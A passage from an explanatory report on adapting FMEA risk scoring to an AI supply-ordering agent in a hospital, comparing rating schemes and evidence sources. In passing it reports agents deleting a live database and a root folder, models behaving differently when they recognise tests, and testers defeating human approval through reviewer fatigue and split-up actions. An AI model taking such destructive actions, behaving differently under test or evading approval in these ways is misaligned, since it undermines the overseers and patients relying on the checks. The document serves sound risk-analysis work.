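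Some of MAST's failure modes do not apply to other arrangements of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents with a shared workspace and a common coordinator. Three of the modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, depend on that shared process and do not arise between agents that each keep their own context. The supply agent works with no other agents, so the FMEA team can drop the modes about ignoring or withholding information from another agent. But the supply agent works from one continuous record, so it could still repeat steps or lose history.

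*AgentDoG* (2026), a safety framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the easiest of the three to use in an FMEA because its categories match the columns. It separates the source of a risk, the way it shows in the agent's behaviour and the resulting harm, which correspond to cause, failure mode and effect. Many earlier lists mix these up by putting "prompt injection" (malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input) beside "unauthorised access", although the first is a cause and the second is something the agent does as a result.

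The table matches the five functions to the two lists that cover ordinary failures.

| Function | Possible failure at the hospital | Nearest mode in *AgentDoG* | Nearest mode in MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the task | Treats an emergency drug as waste | Flawed planning or reasoning | Failure to ask for clarification |
| Plan | Cancels one supplier before arranging another | Flawed planning or reasoning | No close match |
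| Call a tool | Sends the same order twice | Improper tool use | Step repetition |
| Read the result | Takes part of the stock for all of it | Improper tool use, through unchecked tool output | No close match |
| Report | States that a missing delivery has arrived | Inaccurate or unverified information | Incorrect verification |

The lists supply general types, so the team has to add the specific drug, storeroom and delivery. Barsalou similarly advises teams to consult an old FMEA but adapt its ratings to the new process instead of copying them.

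### Three rows for the supply agent

The hospital's full worksheet might have a hundred rows. These three, with invented ratings, are enough to show how it works.

| | Emergency drug | Storeroom | Duplicate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Interpret the task | Read the result | Call a tool |
| Failure mode | Cancels the standing order for an emergency drug as waste | Counts only the connected storeroom | Places the same order twice |
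| Effect | A patient needs the drug and the ward has none | The ward runs short and borrows from a neighbour, delaying treatment | The ward pays for goods it doesn't need |
| Cause | "Waste" has no definition, and the drug often expires unused | The other storeroom is not in the stock data | The ordering tool times out and the agent tries again |
| Existing safeguard | Manager's weekly check | Manager's weekly check | Clerk compares deliveries with orders |
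| Severity | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Detectability | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Risk priority number | 216 | 252 | 72 |

The emergency drug gets a 9 for severity because a patient could die without it. The team expects the failure to be rare, because most of the agent's dozen cancellations a month are for ordinary supplies. But the failure would be hard to catch, since packs already on the shelf last for months and the weekly check shows nothing wrong until they expire.

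The team judges counting only one storeroom to be less serious because the neighbouring ward can usually lend catheters. But nurses already use the other storeroom from time to time, and the manager's weekly check relies on the same incomplete data as the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI in which each failure mode also has an observable signal. Here, the hospital could watch for a fall in recorded catheter use while the number of patients stays the same. Adding this signal would be a good reason to lower the score of 7.

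Time-outs are common, so duplicate orders get an 8 for likelihood. The duplicates cost little and are easy to notice, since the clerk sees two identical deliveries.

### Adding a safeguard and rating again

For each row it wants to improve, the team writes down an action, a person responsible and a due date. For the emergency drug, it decides that a pharmacist must approve every cancellation. The ordering software will hold each one until a pharmacist accepts or rejects it, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent asking for approval.

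The team expects the pharmacist to catch most mistaken cancellations, so it lowers the detectability score from 8 to 4. Severity stays at 9 because a patient who needs the missing drug is in as much danger as before, and likelihood stays at 3 because the agent will propose the cancellation just as often. The new risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, half the old one.

The quick reference guide recommends better detection only as a last resort. For a severity of 9 or 10, it recommends trying to remove the cause first. The hospital could do this by making the ordering software block cancellations of anything on a list of emergency items. If the list was complete, and this lowered likelihood to 1 and left detectability at 8, the result would be 9 × 1 × 8 = 72.

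Severity is the hardest rating to change. Barsalou describes a university that used FMEA to assess plans for new housing. It rated the risk of high renovation costs 7 for severity, with a risk priority number of 560. The university then switched to interior rooms with layouts that were easy to alter, and severity fell to 3 and the risk priority number to 210. A comparable change for the ward would be to keep a reserve of emergency drugs that the agent doesn't manage, so that a cancelled order would no longer leave a patient without treatment.

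The 4 for detectability remains a judgement until somebody tests how many bad cancellations a pharmacist catches. Microsoft's tests give reason to doubt it, because getting past human approval was the most consistently exploited weakness. One route was fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Another was to split a harmful action into small steps, none of which seemed to need review. This case differs because those testers were trying to defeat the safeguard, and three cancellations a week should not exhaust anyone. But a pharmacist who is told, correctly, that the drug has expired unused three times in a row could still approve a bad cancellation for the same reason the agent proposed it.

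The approval might not help much with the storeroom either. If the agent proposes to cancel the catheter order, the pharmacist will see 45 days' supply, a figure calculated from the same incomplete data, so the team leaves that row at 252.

### What is wrong with the product

A team that works down the original list in order of risk priority number deals first with the storeroom failure, which delays a treatment, and second with the emergency drug failure, which is the most likely to kill somebody. The arithmetic is correct, but multiplication gives the three ratings equal weight, so a 6 for likelihood can make up for a lower severity.

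The ratings are also ordinal, meaning they give an order but not distances. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists treating such rankings as quantities among the method's serious technical flaws. In the three rows, if the team had used a scale on which a delayed treatment scored 5 instead of 6, the order of severity would be the same. But the storeroom's number would fall to 5 × 6 × 7 = 210, and the emergency drug would move into first place.

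Small disagreements can have large effects for a similar reason. Raising the emergency drug's likelihood from 3 to 4 increases its risk priority number by 72 to 288, the highest in the table, while raising the duplicate order's likelihood by one point adds only 9. If the team instead lowered the storeroom's detectability from 7 to 6, the first two rows would tie at 216.

The possible results are also unevenly spaced. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011), a column in Quality Digest, counts 1,000 possible combinations of ratings but only 120 different products. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) adds that 88 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000 is therefore empty. The highest number is 1,000 and the next is 900. The low values are crowded, and 24 different combinations produce 72. One of them is the duplicate order,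 at 3 × 8 × 3. Another is 9 × 4 × 2, which could describe a life-threatening failure that happens slightly more often than the cancelled drug order but that staff nearly always catch.

Engineers have proposed several other formulas. One leaves detectability out and multiplies severity by likelihood. Another, which the international standard IEC 60812 has included since 2018, adds the three ratings together. Adding makes sense if each step on a scale stands for multiplying the real quantity by a fixed amount, such as ten times as many failures, because adding the ratings then has the same effect as multiplying the quantities behind them. A third formula raises a fixed number, usually 3, to the power of each rating and adds the results, so that high ratings dominate. Applied to the three rows, the formulas disagree:

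| Formula | Emergency drug | Storeroom | Duplicate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| S × O × D | 216 | 252 | 72 |
| S × O | 27 | 36 | 24 |
| S + O + D | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 3^S + 3^O + 3^D | 26,271 | 3,645 | 6,615 |

The last two put the emergency drug first, but the exponential formula also ranks a duplicate order above a shortage of catheters because duplicates are frequent. Addition is weak because it produces only 28 different values, and as many as 75 combinations can share one. Ciani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives they compared removes every fault without adding another, and that the traditional product is still suitable in many real cases. They also recommend scales of five levels or fewer, since teams often can't distinguish ten. The hospital team, for example, would struggle to explain why the storeroom is a 7 for detectability and not a 6.

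### The Action Priority table

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook, which offered a replacement for multiplying the three ratings. The team instead looks up the ratings in a table, called Action Priority, and finds High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most, then likelihood, then detectability. The result is a priority for action, not a measurement of risk, so the team doesn't need to treat the ratings as quantities.

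High means that the team must either find an improvement or document why the existing controls are good enough. Medium means that it should do one or the other, and Low means that it may leave the row alone. This is the part of the table for a severity of 9 or 10, as Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's help page, reproduces it:

| Likelihood | Detectability 1 | Detectability 2–4 | Detectability 5–6 | Detectability 7–10 |
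|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The emergency drug, with a likelihood of 3 and a detectability of 8, gets a rating of High. The storeroom and the duplicate order have lower severities, and the table gives Medium for the storeroom and Low for the duplicate order. The first two rows therefore swap places, and the hospital deals with the emergency drug first.

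The approval step sets detectability at 4, which moves the emergency drug from High past Medium to Low, where the handbook requires nothing further. Of the three rows, only the storeroom still requires action. A possible death now has the same priority as a duplicate order because of an untested estimate of how well a pharmacist checks requests. The drug's row would be Medium if the team had chosen 5 for detectability, and High if it had kept 4 but rated likelihood 4 instead of 3.

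The table therefore avoids the product's odd arithmetic but introduces sharp boundaries. A team can guard against these by also looking up the neighbouring ratings. If a change of one point moves a row by two levels, as it does here, the team needs better evidence before leaving the row alone. It can also require a written justification for any row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever priority the table gives, since the handbook allows action on Low rows.

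Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. The table marked 3,199 of them High, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a common threshold for taking action. A company that used the table would have fewer rows to act on if it acted only on High rows, but not if it also acted on Medium ones. The simulation used every rating from 1 to 10 equally often, which a real worksheet is unlikely to do, and Barsalou advises against any fixed threshold in practice. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how far the methods can differ than for estimating workload. For example, a row with a risk priority number of 210 can be rated Low, while the emergency drug, at 216, is rated High.

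### An earlier worksheet for a medical imaging model

Medicine had an FMEA for machine learning before agents came into use. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) applied a method from radiotherapy to a model that detects tumours in scans. They chose radiotherapy as their guide because its clinics already treat patients safely with complicated equipment that can fail in many ways.

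They began by mapping the process, in which a scanner produces an image, the model marks possible tumours, a doctor interprets the result, and treatment follows. The model can't act on the patient. They then rated each failure as if no checks existed, so that existing safeguards would not bias the first round. The hospital's worksheet differs because its ratings take existing safeguards into account from the start, as is usual in the car industry, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

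| Cause of failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is not robust | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Doctor relies on a faulty model output | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Doctor misreads the data | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Model receives unsuitable input | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware fails | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Mercolli and colleagues warn against using these generic values as a reference for a real clinic. They gave the model a 10 for detectability because they had no robustness test results and assumed the worst. A model that is not robust can change its answer after a tiny change in the image. In their demonstration, a barely visible change made a model draw the outline of a liver badly wrong.

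They also had doubts about the arithmetic, including whether the three ratings should be multiplied at all. Their table is a good test of Action Priority, which they did not use. Under it, the model's lack of robustness, which has the highest score at 240, would be only Medium. Of the two rows tied at 120, a doctor's reliance on faulty output would be High and a doctor's misreading would be Low.

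Their definitions also show that the ratings are not proportional to what they measure. On their likelihood scale, a 1 means failure in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases and a 10 means failure in more than 5 per cent, so a tenfold increase in the rating represents a more than 500-fold increase in the failure rate.

Mercolli and colleagues maintain that the method would not change if the AI acted on the patient directly, since the clinic would only have to adapt the ratings and checks. The worksheet's layout would stay the same, but in their example the doctor's review makes an unreliable model acceptable, and they suggest lowering the model's detectability rating in a second round because of that review. An agent that places its own orders has no such review unless the hospital adds one, and the pharmacist reviews only the cancellations.

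### When the goal has no correct function

The imaging model can also be judged against a clear standard, because the patient either has a tumour in that place or doesn't. The supply agent's first row has no such standard. Cancelling the emergency drug is a failure only because the ward manager has explained that preventing shortages matters more than saving money. Under the original instruction, a drug that repeatedly expires on the shelf is a fair example of waste, so the agent performs its function by cancelling the order. The four kinds of "anti function" don't help, because the agent hasn't completely, partly or intermittently failed to cut waste, and the team can't call the cut excessive without first deciding how much is enough.

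Somebody from the finance office might add a row for an agent that keeps ordering an expensive drug nobody uses, perhaps with a severity of 3, a likelihood of 9 and a detectability of 2, giving a risk priority number of 54. The same worksheet can include both rows, even though avoiding one failure makes the other more common. A careful pharmacist will reject some sensible cancellations along with the dangerous ones, so the pharmacist's review improves the manager's row but makes the finance office's worse. The team usually re-rates only the row it set out to improve, and has to remember to check the others.

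Borrowed lists have the same limitation. *AgentDoG* includes "misinterpreting user intent", which assumes that the user had a definite intent. MAST counts a run as a failure when the agents don't achieve the intended objectives of the task. By that definition, a run would not count as a failure if the agent achieved an incomplete objective and left the ward without a vital drug.

As with HAZOP, the worksheet becomes useful only once the manager has settled what the agent should do.

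### One row, one failure

The second difficulty is that FMEA, as Barsalou notes, does not consider failures that result from several events happening together. CSIRO's guide similarly warns that the method can miss complex system-level failures.

Suppose the duplicate order is for 84 catheters. The connected shelves already hold 90, so the total rises to 174. Meanwhile, the nurses have started using the other storeroom, and recorded use has fallen from 12 a day to 2. The shelves now seem to hold 174 ÷ 2 = 87 days of supply, so the agent cancels the standing order. The duplicate was given a severity of 3 because it wasted a little money. Here it also adds to the apparent supply that leads the agent to cancel the order, and the ward later runs short, but the duplicate's row still shows 72 and a priority of Low.

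The team could add a row for the combination now that someone has identified it, but adding every combination is impractical. A worksheet with 100 rows has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and most of them would be harmless or absurd. The order of events also matters, since a duplicate order that arrives after the cancellation would help the ward.

Agents are especially prone to such chains because each result becomes part of the input for the next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents as combining the unpredictability of language models with the compounding effects of decisions made in a real environment. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from software development that agents' faults spread. It gathered 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes from 40 widely used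 software projects, examined 385 faults by hand, and found that the resulting failures rarely stayed within one component. Programmers had noticed and fixed most of these faults, so they may differ from faults in a hospital that nobody reports because nothing appears to be broken.

Mercolli and colleagues added a fault tree to handle combinations of failures. Analysts start with the final accident and work backwards, joining causes with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where several must happen together. In their tree, a faulty model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctor also fails to notice it. The hospital could draw the same kind of branch for the emergency drug, in which the agent proposes a bad cancellation and the pharmacist approves it.

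An "and" offers less protection when the two failures share a cause. Suppose one proposed cancellation in 100 is dangerous and the pharmacist misses one dangerous request in 10. If the pharmacist judges independently, one proposed cancellation in 1,000 is both dangerous and approved. If the pharmacist sees only the agent's explanation and accepts it, the figure is close to one in 100, about the same as with no pharmacist. Microsoft recommends preparing approval requests from the underlying tool call rather than the agent's description of it, which removes one shared source of error, but the storeroom would still be missing from the data.

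A fault tree also needs faults at the ends of its branches, and the original catheter case has none because nothing broke.

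## Where ratings of severity, likelihood and detectability come from

The ratings in the hospital's worksheet are invented, and a real team would need evidence for each one. A company that has made the same brake hose for ten years can count how many hoses customers have returned. The hospital has a new instruction, a language model that its supplier may replace within months, and no history with either. It can still collect useful evidence, but most of that evidence is easy to misread.

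### Severity and permissions

An agent can't directly do more than its tools allow, so its permissions set an upper limit on severity. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, whether people can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself. The guidance also separates permission to read a system from permission to change it. An analyst could go through the supply agent's four tools like this:

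| Tool | What it changes | Can staff undo it? | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | Nothing | Nothing to undo | None directly |
| Place orders | Deliveries and spending | Usually, until the supplier ships | L2, harm from a recalled product |
| Cancel standing orders | Future deliveries | Only while the stock lasts | L1, harm from a shortage |
| Email suppliers | What outsiders know | No | L4, a leak of confidential information |

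Reversal often has a deadline. A clerk can reinstate a cancelled catheter order in a minute, but the ward still has to wait for delivery. If the supplier takes three days and the ward really uses 12 catheters a day, the cancellation is reversible only while the ward has at least 36 left.

When rating severity, the team should count only the limits on an agent that ordinary software enforces. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents, and they typically wrote an agent's limits into its prompt. One developer said these constraints "are not really constraints", and a security team had caught another developer's agent trying to delete a root folder. If the ban on touching resuscitation equipment is only a sentence in the supply agent's instruction, the team should rate severity as if the ban didn't exist. An agent that works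 through a browser and a whole computer has hardly any software-enforced limits, since it can do whatever a person could do there.

An agent's permissions also give no information about its surroundings, which can affect how severe a failure is. The storeroom failure got a 6 because the neighbouring ward can usually lend catheters. If that ward starts using the same agent with the same gap in its data, both wards could run short in the same week, and the 6 would be too low.

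Published ratings are a poor substitute for this work. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate five examples of agent failures as critical and seven as high, and describe the ratings as illustrative and not validated. They based the ratings on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how easily people could detect the failure, so a team that copied the ratings into an FMEA would count detectability twice.

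Usage data have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, 0.8 per cent of the tool calls were irreversible, which would be two or three of the supply agent's 300 actions a month. But about half of the activity was software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that emails suppliers every day will have a much larger share of irreversible actions. The company's own model, Claude, also estimated how risky the actions were, according to figure captions reposted by MarketNews.

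### Likelihood from incidents, logs and trials

A likelihood needs a unit, such as per cancellation, per action or per month. The supply agent makes about 12 cancellations a month, so if one in 100 is dangerous, the ward can expect a dangerous cancellation roughly every eight months. The rate per action is far lower, because most of the agent's actions aren't cancellations, but the risk adds up over a long run.

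Incident reports show that a failure can happen and how bad it can be. They can't provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the agents that had the same access and caused no trouble. For example, an agent's deletion of PocketOS's live database is good evidence for a severity rating but almost no evidence for a likelihood rating.

The agent's logs include the uneventful cases, but they show only the failures that somebody noticed. The cancelled catheter order, for example, would appear in the log as a success. If staff notice three in ten bad cancellations, then three recorded in the log mean that about ten happened on the ward. The team therefore can't estimate likelihood from the logs without knowing something about detectability.

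In a trial, the team sets up the situation and knows the right answer, so it can catch failures that the ward would miss. But serious failures are usually rare, so the team may run hundreds of trials without seeing one.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent handles 300 test cancellations and gets all of them right. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent. The team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. A rate of 1 per cent would mean an average of 10 failures across 1,000 deployments that each resemble a trial.

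A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. The table shows how many clean trials the team needs for lower rates, and how long the agent would take to reach that many at 12 real cancellations a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 12 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 21 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 20,800 years |

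The last row matters because the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) generally reserves the word "improbable" for mishaps with a probability below one in a million. No hospital could support that rating with trials alone. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues used for their imaging model, even the lowest likelihood rating would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

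One failure in 300 trials suggests a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, but it raises the upper limit on that rate only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. The 300 actions in one month-long run don't count as 300 trials, because each action affects the next. Repeating a few scenarios many times causes the same problem. If the team runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the team has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent. If repeated runs of a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent runs, and the limit is about 5 per cent.

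### Why trials may not resemble use

A simulated ward contains only the situations that its designers thought of. Suppose the nurses switch storerooms in one month out of 20, and the agent then wrongly cancels the standing order eight times out of ten. The failure rate is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent a month. A simulation without the switch will never produce this failure, and one that always includes the switch will produce it 80 per cent of the time. To get a realistic figure, the team has to estimate separately how often the situation arises and how often the agent fails in it.

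Some of the IBM developers had similar doubts about published benchmarks. One told Lee and colleagues that unexpected things happen in a live environment, and that controlled tests may not show how an agent adapts to them. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in real use. The team also can't simply add new trials to old ones after the model is updated or the instruction changes.

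### Detectability and the timing of checks

A check helps only if the failure changes something the check measures. The ward manager's weekly review doesn't help with the unconnected storeroom, because that failure changes nothing the review measures.

The check must also come early enough. Suppose the hospital replaces the manager's review with a weekly hand count that never misses a shortage. The storeroom has just run empty, and the connected shelves hold 90 catheters, enough for 7.5 days. Delivery takes three days, so staff have 4.5 days to notice that no order is on its way. A weekly count falls within that period only 64 per cent of the time (4.5 ÷ 7), while a daily count always does.

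The team can measure how well a person detects failures by planting some. For example, it could add 20 bad cancellations to the pharmacist's approval requests over several months and set the software to block them whatever the pharmacist decides. If the pharmacist rejects 16, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 60 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even 60 per cent may be too high, because planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, and a pharmacist who sees several bad requests a month may read the rest more carefully than one who sees one a year.

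IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. These records are easy to collect but ambiguous. A pharmacist who approves everything may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may be making good ones. An approval after two seconds is more informative, because nobody can check a drug's history that fast.

Developers also use other language models to check their agents. Of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 14 validated their agents' actions, often with a second agent or a model acting as judge, and 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent. These validators can fail too, so the team must measure their failure rate before lowering a detectability rating.

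### An experiment in which every check passed

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, give an example of a check that detects nothing. They tested an early-stage agent system for auditing, whose tasks included finding debts that a company had failed to record. They generated sets of ten documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of them, they made both a clean set and a set with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. The other 20 had only a clean set, for a total of 220 runs.

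The system had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents never received any others to compare each one with. That component still reported "pass" every time, and another component reported no findings for any document.

The system missed the planted error in all 100 runs that contained one, but an analyst who trusted these reports would count no failures in 220 runs and conclude that the failure rate was below about 1.4 per cent.

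The researchers had also built monitors that ignored the system's conclusions and examined its processing records, including how completely it extracted information and how long each stage took. They expected the amount of variation in these records to distinguish runs with errors from clean runs, but it did not. One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run, with or without an error, because the system was misreading documents.

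Boston and colleagues sorted the monitors' 10,453 findings with an adapted form of FMEA. Its three factors are severity, probability and exposure. Exposure replaces detection and measures how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They took four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, and every finding fell into one of the middle two, critical or marginal. The 10,210 marginal findings went to automatic tracking and the 243 critical ones to people, which reduced the number for human review by a factor of 43.

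That reduction is weaker evidence than it looks. A flaw in the test simulator produced 220 of the 243 critical findings, because the simulator counted hidden computer files as documents and so reported missing documents in every run. Boston and colleagues disclose this and point out that the reduction would be 445-fold without those findings. But nine in ten of the findings sent to people concerned the simulator, not the agent system.

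The researchers also used a simpler sorting method than the one they describe. They sorted by severity alone, because a single artificial test could not supply meaningful values for probability or exposure. They had assigned a severity to each monitor beforehand, and the findings in each category match those assignments. The experiment therefore shows that software can sort findings by labels assigned in advance, but not that those labels identify the most dangerous findings.

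The experiment covered one system and one audit procedure, with no data from real use. Both faults affected every run in the same way, and Boston and colleagues expect that a fault triggered only by certain documents would hide fewer errors. Still, the result is a good argument for keeping a detection rating, because the missed accounting errors would get a 10 for detectability in an ordinary FMEA and the adapted version has no place to record that.

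### The MIL-STD-882E matrices

The military standard also leaves out detection. The team looks up severity and probability in a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
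| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "negligible" includes losses below $100,000. Probability here is that of the mishap, not the agent's error, so a good check lowers it.

Cancelling the emergency drug order could be rated catastrophic and remote, which gives Serious. A duplicate order could be rated negligible and frequent, which gives Medium. A possible death can never be rated Low in this matrix, whereas the car industry's Action Priority table allowed a Low rating once the hospital had added a pharmacist. To go below Medium, the hospital would have to eliminate the hazard, for example by removing the agent's permission to cancel the drug order. Under the standard, no amount of training or warning is enough to lower the rating that far.

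The rating also determines who must accept the risk. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a conference talk on the standard's definitions, lists a senior acquisition executive for High risks and a programme manager for Medium and Low ones. A hospital could similarly require its board's approval for a High risk, so that a ward manager under pressure to save money couldn't accept it alone.

When numerical data are missing, the standard allows teams to describe probability in words, such as "unlikely, but possible". It makes an exception for software, on the grounds that historical data can't establish how often a software function will fail. A second matrix therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. The table applies the first four categories of control to the supply agent and leaves out the fifth, which is for software with no effect on safety.

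| Category | Arrangement at the hospital | Index if a patient could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The agent cancels orders and nobody can step in before harm | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The agent cancels orders, but an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A pharmacist must complete each cancellation, with independent safeguards behind it | 2 |
| 4. Influential | The agent gives advice and a clerk decides | 3 |

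The index sets how much work the team must do and is not a measure of risk. For an index of 1, the team must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If the team leaves any of this unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the manager must decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

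This is a problem for a language model, because nobody can inspect its billions of numerical weights the way a programmer inspects code. On a strict reading, an agent would therefore remain a High risk if it could kill a patient and nobody could stop it in time. The pharmacist's involvement doesn't automatically move the agent to category 3, since that category requires independent safeguards and the pharmacist may see only the agent's data.

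These tables come from the 2012 text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, lists an amendment dated September 2023.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

The car standard ISO 26262 rates severity from 0 to 3, exposure from 0 to 4 and controllability from 0 to 3. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily an average driver in suitable condition could avoid the harm, and a higher number means it is harder to avoid. None of the three ratings measures how often the part fails, so the team can use the scheme before it has failure data.

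According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers add the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest safety requirements, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gives no level.

The hospital team might rate the emergency drug 3 for severity, 2 for exposure because patients rarely need it, and 3 for controllability because nurses couldn't find a replacement in time. The total is 8, which is level B. The team might rate the storeroom failure 2 for severity, 3 for exposure, and 1 for controllability because nurses can borrow catheters from the neighbouring ward. That total is 6, which gets no level. If the neighbouring ward has none to lend one night, controllability rises to 3 and the total to 8, which is also level B.

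Under the standard, a duplicate order gets a severity rating of zero, so the analysis leaves it out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of harm, which covers only injury to people and so would also exclude wasted money and leaked information.

Automation affects controllability more than any other rating. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that some car systems will move to stricter levels as drivers become less available to help. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that high levels become unavoidable with no driver to intervene, and that engineers must also re-examine the older components the automated system relies on. If nobody can intervene in time, every hazard gets a 3 for controllability, and the rating no longer helps distinguish between hazards.

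*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the vehicle's own fallback instead of the driver's reaction. In a fallback, the vehicle must hand control to a backup and reach a safe state before a deadline. The rating is based on the lower confidence limit of the backup's success rate rather than the rate itself. For example, if a backup works in 20 out of 20 tests, the lower limit is 86 per cent. Engineers must also report the conditions, the definition of failure and the number of tests.

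Shinde and colleagues also compare the fallback the designers intended with the one achievable in a given situation. A car designed to pull over can't do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. At the hospital, the fallback could be for software to repeat last month's order whenever stock fell below 84 catheters, but this wouldn't work if the count included expired packs. Shinde and colleagues offer their scheme as a supplement to the standard and don't set pass marks.

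The software matrix in MIL-STD-882E best fits an agent whose operator can't intervene in time. It has a category for that case, needs no failure rate, and leads to specific work. But it gives every potentially fatal action by such an agent an index of 1, so it is too coarse to rank those actions. The team could use exposure from ISO 26262 to decide which ones to examine first.

### How developers set priorities

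Developers don't seem to use any of these schemes consistently. In interviews at IBM, Lee and colleagues gave each developer five risks, chosen at random from those the developer had marked as relevant to their product, and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order.

The developers mainly considered how serious the consequences would be, often for the product, and how ready they were to deal with them. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures after release, 11 regulation and nine business objectives. At the hospital, considering business objectives would favour the finance office's concern about waste over a rare shortage that no customer has complained about.

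Developers considered likelihood mostly in terms of their confidence in the technology, which 14 of them mentioned. One no longer worried much about agents inventing tool calls because they "don't hallucinate anymore", especially with larger models. That may be true, but 300 trials without an invented tool call would be better evidence.

Some developers also gave a risk higher priority when nobody yet knew how to mitigate it, and lower priority when the solution looked easy. This helps a team start early on hard problems, but it should not delay a quick fix for a deadly failure. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, and 15 said that some risks belonged to other teams or were outside their responsibilities.

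The counts show how many people raised a subject, not how many would agree if asked. All 35 worked for one company and had already dealt with agent risks, so they may be more aware of these risks than most developers. Even so, ten struggled to assess risks because they lacked suitable examples, correct answers to compare against, or realistic tests.

### Whether to score without data

A rating is arguably better left blank when nobody has evidence for it. A guessed likelihood of 3 looks the same on a worksheet as a 3 based on 10,000 trials, and it has the same effect when the ratings are multiplied. The Department of Defense's decision to leave probability out of its software matrix reflects the same concern.

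But the hospital still has to decide what to fix first. If the worksheet doesn't give an order, somebody will choose one without writing down the reasons, perhaps based on what mattered to the IBM developers. A reader may also mistake a blank for a low risk.

Ranges avoid some of these problems. The team writes down the lowest and highest ratings that it could defend and works out the risk priority number for both:

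| | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug | 9 | 2–6 | 7–10 | 126–540 |
| Storeroom | 5–7 | 5–7 | 6–9 | 150–441 |
| Duplicate order | 3 | 7–9 | 2–4 | 42–108 |

The duplicate order ranks last no matter which values the team picks from these ranges. The score ranges for the other two rows overlap almost completely, so the original scores of 216 and 252 did not justify putting the storeroom first. The team can rank those two by severity or look for the missing fact that is easiest to obtain. For example, a nurse could record how often colleagues use the other storeroom for a week, which would narrow the likelihood range for the storeroom row.

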